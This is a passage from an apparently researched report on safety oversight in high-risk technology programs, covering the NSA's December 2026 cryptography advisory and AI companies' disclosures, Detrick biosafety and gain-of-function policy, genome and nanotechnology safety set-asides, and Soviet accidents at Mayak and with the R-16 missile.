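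The competition took about eight years, much longer than the NSA would have needed to supply a design. It also relied on unpaid work by people who wanted to build their reputations by finding flaws. It was not completely open, because NIST consulted the NSA in private. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had submitted rival designs, sued NIST in 2022 for records of those discussions. Still, the designs and the reasons for them were public, so the NSA could not have kept a known attack out of the debate by asking one company to stay silent.

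### The AI findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to these quantum-resistant methods, known as post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." President Trump had already ordered a faster transition in June.

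In their own account on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they moved up their switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

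Outsiders had to infer the rest from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He wrote that RSA might still serve, but only as a stopgap. SMBlog reached a similar conclusion about the curves and took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring.

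On November 30, Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattices, including a quantum attack on some problems related to NIST's new standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and announced on December 3 that it "remains confident" in the standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that this assurance seemed to cover only the published research. For the secret findings, the public had to rely on the companies and on the NSA's continued recommendation of the new methods.

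Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses, which no public evidence settles. Either the agency knew and left American systems exposed to keep reading foreign ones, or its mathematicians had missed something that two companies' models found within months of each other.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters's anonymous sources said the agency was considering whether to require security clearances and a first look at any significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing an attack before people can replace the affected systems would help criminals. But a first look would also let the NSA use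 a weakness against foreign targets before anyone repaired it, and the companies' researchers might not be free to warn the public.

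## Laboratory safety in biological weapons and biodefense programs

Like the NSA, the Army laboratories at Camp Detrick in Maryland worked on both attack and defense. They developed biological weapons from 1943 until President Nixon ended the program in 1969. They also developed many of the precautions that microbiologists now use to avoid catching the diseases they study. Detrick learned to protect its staff because so many of them fell ill, but it gave much less protection to people outside its laboratories.

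### Infections at Detrick

Detrick had a safety program from May 1943, but at first its scientists handled dangerous microbes on open benches. *Pandora's Gamble* (Young, 2023) cites an estimate by the camp's surgeon that between 13 and 48 percent of laboratory workers became infected, depending on the microbe. Seventy people caught diseases from their work in 1944 and 1945. Of the 17 who contracted brucellosis during the war, at least nine became permanently disabled or had to leave the service. The danger extended to support staff such as Sherwood Davis, who washed laboratory glassware and fell ill in 1950.

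Arnold Wedum, a physician and bacteriologist, joined in 1946 and ran the safety program until 1972. By 1955, his division had 25 to 30 people. *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, written by two former members of the division, Barbeito and Kruse, calls it the largest biological safety organization ever assembled. Wedum found that many researchers didn't want safety rules to interfere with their science. In 1964, he told a group of safety experts that medical personnel were more reluctant than engineers or chemists to let outsiders examine their whole research process.

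His division's most important equipment was the ventilated safety cabinet, which draws air away from the worker and filters it before releasing it. The most protective type is sealed, and the worker reaches in through attached gloves. Wedum (1953) reported in *Safety Program at Camp Detrick 1944 to 1953* that hospitalizations for laboratory infections doubled from 14 in 1949 to 28 in 1951 as research expanded. Cabinets became common in 1951, and hospitalizations fell to 22 the next year. The staff of one newly equipped building worked on brucellosis throughout 1952 without a case, which had never happened before at Detrick. Infections continued "with monotonous regularity" in three buildings that had few or no cabinets.

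The buildings handled different diseases, so the comparison between them was not controlled. Wedum also thought that no equipment could make up for a careless supervisor. But the contrast was strong enough for him to predict that Detrick could nearly eliminate laboratory infections.

The main obstacle was a shortage of engineers to build and install the cabinets. Most outside contractors couldn't do the work because of the vaccinations it required and the risk of illness. Wedum wrote that this left him with "the hard choice of permitting additional illnesses among employees" or ordering the work to stop. He let some existing projects continue if a solution was in sight but refused new hazardous ones without adequate equipment. The shortage was already holding up parts of three research programs.

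Wedum therefore had more power than Stafford Warren had in the Manhattan Project, and Detrick's managers needed safety equipment to do their research. But they didn't give him enough staff. He planned to drop formal safety courses in bacteriology unless he got more people, and he listed safety checks on new buildings among the jobs his division was not doing adequately.

### Cabinets and vaccines

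By 1953, more than 250 Detrick employees were receiving ten vaccines each. Detrick required laboratory workers to be vaccinated, with experimental vaccines if no licensed one existed, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011). Some of these were ineffective, and one put 14 people in the hospital with the disease it was meant to prevent. Detrick developed several of its vaccines with the help of Operation Whitecoat, which used human volunteers, according to the Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015).

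Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents*, went through Detrick's records to find out how much each precaution had helped. Protective clothing and training prevented most infections with microbes that rarely cause disease in small doses, such as anthrax. For three diseases that people can catch from a very small dose, infections continued after the cabinets arrived and fell sharply only after better vaccines became available:

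| Disease | Infections a year with cabinets but no effective vaccine | Infections a year after the new vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Tularemia | 15 | 1 |
| Q fever | 3.4 | 0 |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The cabinets may have been better than these figures suggest. The National Research Council thought the cabinets had given limited protection probably because workers had not kept up their skill in using them.

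The Army counted 452 laboratory infections at Detrick between 1943 and 1969, or about 16 a year. The figure comes from *Managing Occupational Exposures to Potential Bioterrorist Agents* (2004), by USAMRIID, the Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, which took over defensive research at Detrick. At least one of the infected workers died, of inhaled anthrax in 1951, according to the National Research Council.

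From 1989 to 2002, USAMRIID had five infections, and everyone recovered. More than 350 people worked in its laboratories each year, so the rate was about one infection per 1,000 person-years (5 ÷ (350 × 14) ≈ 0.001). Safer practices explain only part of the improvement over earlier weapons research, because defensive research used highly concentrated microbes less often.

### Why a weapons program helped found biosafety

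Infections at Detrick disabled skilled people whom the program needed. Wedum estimated in his report that 16 wartime cases of brucellosis had each caused 177 days of lost time, or nearly eight years in total. Like the Manhattan Project's doctors, Wedum could defend much of his work as a service to production.

Detrick was also unusually good at counting infections. Its doctors stored blood samples from the staff and tested them each year to find infections that caused no symptoms. They assumed every infection came from the laboratory until they could prove otherwise. Workers received free treatment and were not punished for reporting an accident. With so many infections in one place, Wedum's staff could see whether a new cabinet or vaccine reduced them. But they often couldn't explain how a particular person had become infected, and a joint study with New York University in the 1950s failed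 to identify the main causes.

Vogel, a historian of the program, argues that Detrick began developing its safety technology partly to keep its work secret. An outbreak in a nearby town could have exposed the work as well as harmed people.

Secrecy slowed the spread of Detrick's safety methods. When Wedum held the first biological safety conference in 1955, all 14 participants came from the Army's three biological warfare sites and needed secret clearances to attend. From 1957, the conferences included unclassified sessions for outsiders, starting with the Department of Agriculture's safety staff. In 1984, federal health agencies published a biosafety manual for civilian laboratories that drew on Detrick's experience.

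### Families and the public

Wedum's program protected the public mainly by keeping microbes inside the buildings, which occasionally failed. His 1953 report describes the wives of two workers who caught laboratory diseases although neither woman worked in the buildings concerned. One apparently caught psittacosis from her husband, and the other developed Q fever although her husband had not been ill. Neither had received the vaccines that Detrick gave its workers. Still, the program had no accident comparable to the 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people.

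In other cases, the Army released bacteria among the public on purpose. It wanted to learn how a biological attack would spread, and it used species it believed were harmless. At congressional hearings in 1977, Pentagon witnesses admitted to spraying bacteria and chemical particles over San Francisco, St. Louis, Minneapolis and 236 other populated places, according to Deseret News' *Army has unleashed bacteria on unwary crowds for years*. PBS reports that agents dropped light bulbs filled with bacteria onto the New York subway tracks in 1966.

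The releases were deliberate, but the Army did not intend to make anyone ill, so any resulting illness would have been a safety failure. An elderly man named Edward Nevin died of an infection about six months after the San Francisco tests of 1950. His family sued the government in 1981, arguing that the supposedly harmless bacteria had killed him, and lost. The link is uncertain because the infection began in a hospital, where such bacteria can also spread from other sources. At Detrick, a laboratory worker with a fever would have received a blood test and an investigation. Nevin's doctors had no reason to look for a connection because the Army had not told the public about the tests.

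### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to news organizations and two US senators. The attack killed five people and started a rapid expansion of biodefense work. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at USAMRIID, a biodefense laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

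Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from less than $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to several billion dollars a year. It is hard to say how much of this paid for safety, because budgets use the word "biodefense" for three different activities:

| Activity | What it pays for | Who it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Vaccines, drugs and tests | People exposed in an attack or outbreak |
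| Laboratory safety | Cabinets, training, inspections and medical care for staff | Laboratory workers and their neighbors |
| Threat research | Studies of what a pathogen or an attacker could do | Nobody directly, though the results may guide defenses |

Only the money for laboratory safety clearly counts as safety spending. Most of the new money went to research and countermeasures, including $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004 to buy vaccines and drugs for emergencies. The research required new buildings with special airflow and filters. Those features could count as safety spending, but much of that money protected people from hazards that the new research brought into the buildings.

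The categories also overlap, since vaccines against biological weapons can protect laboratory staff. Detrick's immunization program eventually served workers at 117 outside sites, but it stopped in 1999 because the sites could no longer meet the requirements for monitoring experimental vaccines. The Army's main supplier had closed its vaccine plant in 1998. As a result, when biodefense research expanded after 2001, many new laboratory workers could not get vaccines that had protected Detrick's staff in the 1960s. The government had good reasons to regulate experimental vaccines more strictly, but it expanded the research without replacing the protection they had provided.

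### Laboratories that nobody counted

Most of the new laboratories were at biosafety level 3, for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in. Level 4 is for deadly, exotic microbes that usually have no treatment. By 2008, 1,362 level 3 laboratories had registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*. Only laboratories that worked with certain microbes and toxins had to register, so the total was higher.

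In 2007, GAO asked 12 federal agencies about the expansion and found that none was responsible for tracking all these laboratories or judging the risk from their growth. In 2009, GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser choose one body to determine how many laboratories the country needed and how much risk they posed together. It also found that the United States had no national standards for designing, building and maintaining such laboratories.

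The number of laboratories matters even if each one is safe. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that infects someone outside. For 1,362 such laboratories:

**chance of at least one such accident in a year = 1 − 0.9999¹³⁶² ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent**

With 400 laboratories, the chance would be about 4 percent. An inspector visiting any one laboratory would find the same small risk in both cases, so somebody has to assess the total risk. The real probability is unknown and varies by laboratory.

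Accident reports don't provide a good estimate either. The National Research Council found that laboratories reported 395 possible releases of listed microbes and toxins between 2003 and 2009, but only seven infections. The number of reports per year rose from 8 in 2004 to 192 in 2009, partly because research grew and because a broad definition covered even minor spills. The council also cited a concern that laboratories might hide accidents to avoid scrutiny from the agencies that funded them. Detrick had reduced this problem by promising not to punish workers. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) argues that, for laboratories in general, published counts are probably too low because many accidents don't have to be reported.

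In June 2014, CDC scientists in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria they wrongly believed were dead to laboratories not equipped to handle live ones. About 80 employees may have been exposed. The next month, the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with a dangerous bird flu virus and shipped it to another laboratory. Around the same time, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, although only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have the virus. None of these incidents made anyone ill.

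The CDC temporarily stopped shipping dangerous biological materials from its high-containment laboratories. According to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, GAO reported in July 2014 that oversight was still fragmented and relied on laboratories to police themselves. Agencies had built laboratories to suit their own missions and available funding, without a government-wide plan. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times laboratories had failed to kill microbes completely between 2003 and 2015, as had happened with the CDC's anthrax.

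### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, two scientific teams with NIH funding announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread among people. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape or that someone might copy the work. Both studies were gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, although many such experiments are harmless.

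The government has changed its policy several times since:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| December 2017 | Ended the pause and set up a health department review of proposals before funding |
| May 2024 | Issued a broader policy covering more pathogens and experiments |
| May 2025 | Ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy |
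| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for seven kinds of such research |

Under the 2017 review process, NIH paid for most of the research and also decided which proposals to send to the health department's reviewers, who saw only a few in the first years. NIH therefore had a reason to interpret the rules narrowly, though its scientists knew the research better than most outsiders.

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it can show which changes in a natural virus are dangerous and help scientists prepare vaccines before an outbreak. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the new ban will make it harder to respond to future epidemics. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infection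 Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns among biosafety experts.

Opponents reply that the experiments may create a danger that would never have arisen naturally. They also doubt that knowing about a possible mutation speeds up vaccine development much, since scientists can study viruses already circulating in animals and people. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether safer research could provide the same information.

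Detrick's record partly supports each side's argument. It shows that training, equipment and vaccines can greatly reduce infections, but that even a well-run laboratory still has some. At USAMRIID's rate from 1989 to 2002, ten laboratories with 20 workers each would have, on average, about one infection every five years. Laboratories that work with enhanced viruses may take stricter precautions, and an infection does not always start an outbreak. But most diseases Detrick studied in its early years did not spread easily between people, so an accident usually harmed only the worker. An accident with a virus that spreads easily could harm millions of people who had no say in the experiment.

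The COVID-19 pandemic made this dispute much more political. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. A government can decide whether an experiment is worth its risk without knowing where the virus came from.

### The 2026 ban

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 led NIH to suspend 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The White House approved the permanent policy 14 months later, on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspended projects stayed on hold while agencies worked out the details.

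Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a policy that bars funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it more transmissible or undermining vaccines against it. The policy appears to apply to all pathogens, not only those that might cause a pandemic. Researchers must assess their own work before applying for money, and a new government board will review any proposal that might fall under the ban. The board advises the funding agency, so it has less power than an independent safety authority that could stop a project itself. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

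In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who wanted stricter rules worry about its vague wording. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Researchers who can't tell whether an experiment is legal may drop it even if it is safe and useful.

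The government planned to start enforcing the policy in mid-November 2026. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, although a group of federal agencies will consider how to regulate it. A company can therefore still use its own money for an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund, unless another law forbids it. The policy does not ban the use of AI in biology, but a second group will monitor it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

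## Fixed budget shares in the genome and nanotechnology programs

NASA's safety staff got most of their money from the programs they checked. A set-aside avoids part of this problem by reserving a fixed minimum share of a program's budget for safety, or for social and ethical research, before anyone divides up the rest. Some people have proposed set-asides for government AI budgets.

Even with a fixed budget share, someone has to decide what counts toward it, who spends the money and who checks the spending. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, had a set-aside for research on ethical, legal and social questions. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on materials and devices built at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometers, never had a set-aside. It only reported what its agencies had chosen to spend on studying risks.

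| | Genome project | Nanotechnology initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the share | Project leaders at first, Congress since 1993 | Nobody |
| What counts | Research on ethical, legal and social issues | Research mainly about environmental, health and safety risks |
| Who spends the money | The genome institute, through grants | Each agency separately |
| Who checks | The institute's advisers and occasional outside panels | The White House budget office, which saw totals but not projects |

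### The genome project's 5 percent

In October 1988, James Watson, the genome project's first director at NIH, announced that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its effects on society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes the fears behind this decision. Employers and insurers might use genetic tests to discriminate, and the eugenics movement had already provided a rationale for mass sterilization in the United States.

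NIH's genome center first set aside 3 percent of its budget and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main sponsor, reserved 3 percent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a 1989 hearing about the department's lack of a set-aside. In June 1993, Congress wrote NIH's share into law. The statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 285s. Purpose of Institute*, requires the director to set aside "not less than 5 percent" of the institute's genome funding.

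The amount set aside for ELSI research depends on which budget the percentage applies to. According to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), as the center is now called, sets aside 5 percent of its spending on outside research. NHGRI's *Funding History* (2008) gives a planned budget of $488 million for fiscal 2009, including $102 million for the institute's own laboratories. Five percent of the whole budget would have been $24.4 million, compared with $19.3 million without the laboratories.

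| Fiscal year | Ethics program, $ millions | Share of outside research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.57 | About 3% of the center's whole budget |
| 2016 | 18.9 | At least 5% |
| 2018 | 21 | 5.4% |
| 2019 | 21 | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 22 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 23 | 5.3% |
| 2023 | 23.5 | 5.0% |

The public genome project kept its 5 percent minimum for ethics research even when it faced a competitor. In 1998, a new company called Celera set out to sequence the human genome first, and the public project responded by moving up its own deadline. Its plan for 1998 to 2003 still included new goals for ethics research. The minimum grew with the budget, from about $13.5 million in fiscal 2000 to $18.6 million in fiscal 2003, not counting the institute's own laboratories. These figures are legal minimums rather than actual spending, but by the end of fiscal 1999 NHGRI had spent more than $58 million on the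 program and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million. The race was a mild test of the minimum, because the ethics researchers had no power to delay the sequencing and funding them didn't slow the project.

By about 2014, the program had funded more than 500 projects with over $335 million, according to NHGRI's *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. Most of the money went to academic research, but other kinds of projects also qualified. NHGRI's *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research Advisors* describes training for college teachers and radio broadcasts about genetics for minority audiences.

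Dolan and colleagues credit the research with improving consent forms for genetic studies and helping to bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. They also say it informed the Supreme Court case in which Myriad Genetics lost patents on human genes. At least one of the three researchers worked at a center that the program funded, and many other people campaigned for the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the research mattered. Other governments thought the model worth copying. In 2001, the Netherlands reserved 4 percent of a €189 million genomics program for similar research.

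### Nanotechnology's reported share

Nanomaterials are useful because matter can behave differently at very small sizes, but this may also make them harmful. Some particles can enter cells, and carbon nanotubes have damaged the lungs of rats. Congress gave the nanotechnology initiative a legal basis in 2003 but no money of its own and no power over the agencies' research. The share spent on risks therefore resulted from the agencies' separate decisions.

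The figures below come from GAO through 2010 and from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) after that. The later figures cover "responsible development," a different category that includes risk research, so the comparison is rough.

| Fiscal year | Amount, $ millions | Share of initiative |
|---|---|---|
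| 2006 | 37.7 | 3% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1.1% |

Some of the early growth came from counting more agencies. The total rose by $6.6 million in 2009, the first year it included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which together reported $6.7 million. The FDA had been studying the risks of nanomaterials since 2004, but the total had not included its spending.

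Mislabeled projects also inflated the figures. The National Science Foundation had funded 20 of the 22 projects that auditors rejected from the 2006 total. GAO blamed much of the problem on a change in the reporting categories. Until 2004, agencies could list research on using nanotechnology to improve the environment under its own heading. The new system dropped that heading, so managers put projects on water filters and soil cleanup under risk research, the closest match.

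GAO asked for clearer guidance in 2008, but the government had issued none by February 2012. National Science Foundation officials told GAO that they counted projects with some relevance to risk, although the official definition covered only research aimed primarily at risk. For 2010, GAO questioned projects worth $15.5 million.

Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, gave a House committee a much stricter count. Andrew Maynard had co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology risks before joining a project at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute. His team examined 246 projects that the initiative had listed in its risk research strategy and judged only 62 highly relevant to safety. The estimates for 2006 therefore varied by a factor of five:

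| What counts as risk research in 2006 | $ millions | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All projects in the initiative's risk strategy | 68 | 5.2% |
| The initiative's annual budget report | 37.7 | 2.9% |
| The budget report without GAO's 22 rejected projects | 31 | 2.4% |
| Projects Maynard's team judged highly or substantially relevant | 28.9 | 2.2% |
| Projects Maynard's team judged highly relevant | 12.8 | 1.0% |

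The strictest count leaves out some useful work. A study of a drug made with nanoparticles may show whether the particles build up in the body, even if its purpose is to treat a disease. Maynard's team also found relevant projects missing from the initiative's list, which raised the team's own strictest figure to $20.4 million.

In 2008, Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, threatened to require that 10 percent of the initiative's funding go to risk research. Maynard supported the idea. The White House opposed it, and the committee left the requirement out of its bill, according to Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008). Floyd Kvamme, who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, called a fixed percentage "arbitrary" and said it wasn't feasible to label projects as purely about safety. The mislabeled projects support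 his second point. Kvamme also predicted that risk research's share of funding would probably keep rising without a mandate. The share rose for two years, but by 2024 it was about half its 2010 level.

The 2003 law also requires regular outside reviews by the National Academies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011), the 2006 review found that nobody could yet rigorously assess the risks of engineered nanomaterials and recommended precautions in the meantime. The president's science advisers reached a similar conclusion about the evidence in 2008, and the Academies published their own strategy for risk research in 2012. All six main recommendations in their 2025 review concerned laboratories, equipment and staff. The reviewers had no money to fund the research they identified as missing.

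The president's budget request for 2026, which Congress doesn't have to follow, would cut the initiative by 32 percent from the previous year and its responsible development category by 68 percent. The initiative's funding for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, would fall from $8 million to zero. A 5 percent minimum would have required about $72 million for risk research, more than four times what the president requested for the entire responsible development category.

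### A percentage compared with a fixed sum

Suppose a program spends $1,000 million a year and must reserve 5 percent for safety research. Some of the projects it reports may be ordinary research under a new label, so the amount of actual safety research is:

**safety research = program total × 5% × (1 − relabeled fraction)**

The table compares this with a separate appropriation of $50 million. One-fifth is close to the fraction GAO found mislabeled for 2006. Two-thirds is roughly the share of the initiative's reported $37.7 million that Maynard's strictest count leaves out.

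| Program total, $ millions | Set-aside, none relabeled | One-fifth relabeled | Two-thirds relabeled | Separate appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 17 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 33 | 50 |
| 500 | 25 | 20 | 8 | 50 |

If the program doubles, so does the set-aside, without anyone having to ask for more. But if managers fill two-thirds of the set-aside by relabeling other work as safety research, even the doubled program does less safety research than the separate $50 million would buy. Relabeling is tempting because a manager who is $10 million short of the required share would otherwise have to cancel $10 million of other work.

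Existing projects are harder to count toward a separate appropriation if Congress names the agency and the purpose. But Congress must renew the appropriation every year, while a percentage written into permanent law continues until Congress changes it. Inflation also reduces the value of a fixed sum.

Neither method ties spending to the size of the danger. The number of consumer products containing nanomaterials rose from 212 to more than 600 in the two years before 2008, according to Physics Today. People's exposure depended on what companies sold, and sales could keep growing even if the federal research budget shrank.

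### Money without authority

The genome set-aside lasted much longer than the group that first guided it. From 1990, a working group of outside experts advised NIH and the Department of Energy on the ethics program. It also developed policy proposals and set up task forces on genetic privacy and insurance. In early 1996, Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics. Its chair, law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference with the group's budget and positions. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had limits because it was "not a free-standing commission."

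Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, suggested splitting the project's money equally between sequencing and research on its social consequences. That would have paid for far more of this research, but Collins could still have vetoed the book. After an outside review recommended moving policy work to a new committee under the health secretary, the group's remaining members resigned. It had stopped work by 1997, though the research grants continued.

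Later advisory groups dealt mainly with those grants. In 2005, one of them told the institute that the program was "statutorily not capable" of effectively presenting policy recommendations to Congress or the executive branch. Another panel, in a report published by NHGRI, wanted the program's weak connection to the director's office fixed quickly. Andrews claimed that Watson had once said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done." A House committee had seen a similar weakness in 1992, when it recommended a separate advisory commission.

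Dolan and colleagues also give a more favorable interpretation, that the working group's policy role passed to other federal committees. One of these, set up in 1998, advised the health secretary, who outranked the genome institute's director, on genetic testing. These committees could also draw on research that had barely existed before 1990. In 2020, the ethics program spent about $4 million, or 18 percent of its budget, on training new researchers. Steady funding had created a field of experts whom officials could consult but did not have to follow.

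The Consumer Product Safety Commission lacked both money and authority. About half of the nanotechnology products on sale in 2008 fell under its jurisdiction, but its work on them in 2007 consisted of a $20,000 review of scientific literature. If the commission had received part of a set-aside, it could have paid for laboratory tests. But even if those tests had found a danger, the commission would have had no legal power to require companies to get its approval before selling a product.

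## The same technologies with less outside scrutiny in the Soviet Union

The American programs were often secretive, but people who worried about safety could sometimes get help from outside. Members of Congress and *The Washington Post* forced the AEC to deal openly with its failed cooling tests, and the government published long inquiries into both Shuttle accidents. The Soviet Union developed the same kinds of technology as part of the same rivalry, but it had no independent press or courts and no elected legislature that controlled budgets. Its engineers and inspectors still noticed many dangers, but they had more trouble getting anyone to pay for a repair or accept a delay.

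| Accident | Toll | First official explanation | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak waste tank, 1957 | No agreed figure | None | Officials acknowledged it in 1989 |
| R-16 missile, 1960 | 60 to 150 dead | A marshal died in a plane crash | A Soviet magazine described it in 1989 |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | 1 dead | Twisted parachute lines | The exact cause is still disputed |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | At least 66 dead | Tainted meat | President Yeltsin blamed the military in 1992 |
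| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 dead within months, more later from cancer | Operator errors | Experts acknowledged a control rod flaw in 1987 |

### Plutonium at Mayak

The Mayak plant in the southern Urals, the Soviet counterpart of Hanford, began operating in 1948. It monitored workers' exposure from the start, so their doses are unusually well documented. The average worker received about 200 milligrays or more of external radiation a year until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*. The Manhattan Project's limit of 0.1 roentgen a day allowed 200 to 250 milligrays over 250 working days, so the average dose at Mayak was close to the American maximum. Workers' total doses were substantially larger at Mayak than at Hanford, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*.

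Mayak workers also inhaled plutonium, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* attributes the high exposures to flawed equipment and processes and to ignorance of radiation's effects on the body. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the plant measured external doses and its doctors diagnosed radiation illness. Of the 22,377 workers studied in *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, 43 had suffered acute radiation sickness.

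The medical work was a real investment. Doctors followed the workers' health under a special protocol from the early years, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*. Doses fell gradually after 1953 and eventually averaged no more than 5 milligrays a year. Mayak made these improvements without public pressure, probably in part because it needed its trained staff.

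People downstream got much less protection. Mayak discharged 76 million cubic meters of radioactive waste into the Techa River system, with about 95 percent of the radioactivity released between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. Villagers used the river for drinking and cooking. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream in 1950. The plant cut the discharges sharply after 1951, but people went on living beside the contaminated river. More than 30,000 people were exposed between 1950 and 1961, according to *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023).

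In September 1957, the cooling system of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts the release at 740 petabecquerels, ten times the figure that Shishkina and colleagues use. The larger figure probably includes waste that fell close to the tank. The authorities evacuated the worst-hit settlements within 10 days, but by then residents had received an estimated 650 to 1,300 milligrays. Evacuating settlements 35 to 55 kilometers away took up to 250 days. Officials said nothing in public, so the people waiting could not press for a faster evacuation.

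### Launching for an anniversary

In 1960, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin was in charge of developing the R-16, an intercontinental missile meant as a response to the American Atlas. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, drawing on the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that the work was ahead of schedule, with the first launch planned for July 1961. Nedelin decided to launch by November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

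On October 24, exhausted workers were still repairing the fully fueled missile, with about 250 people close by, when a series of errors, including a wrong switch setting, caused it to explode. The Space Review gives estimates of 60 to 150 dead, including Nedelin. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash and did not mention the other victims. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* dates the first account in the official Soviet press to 1989.

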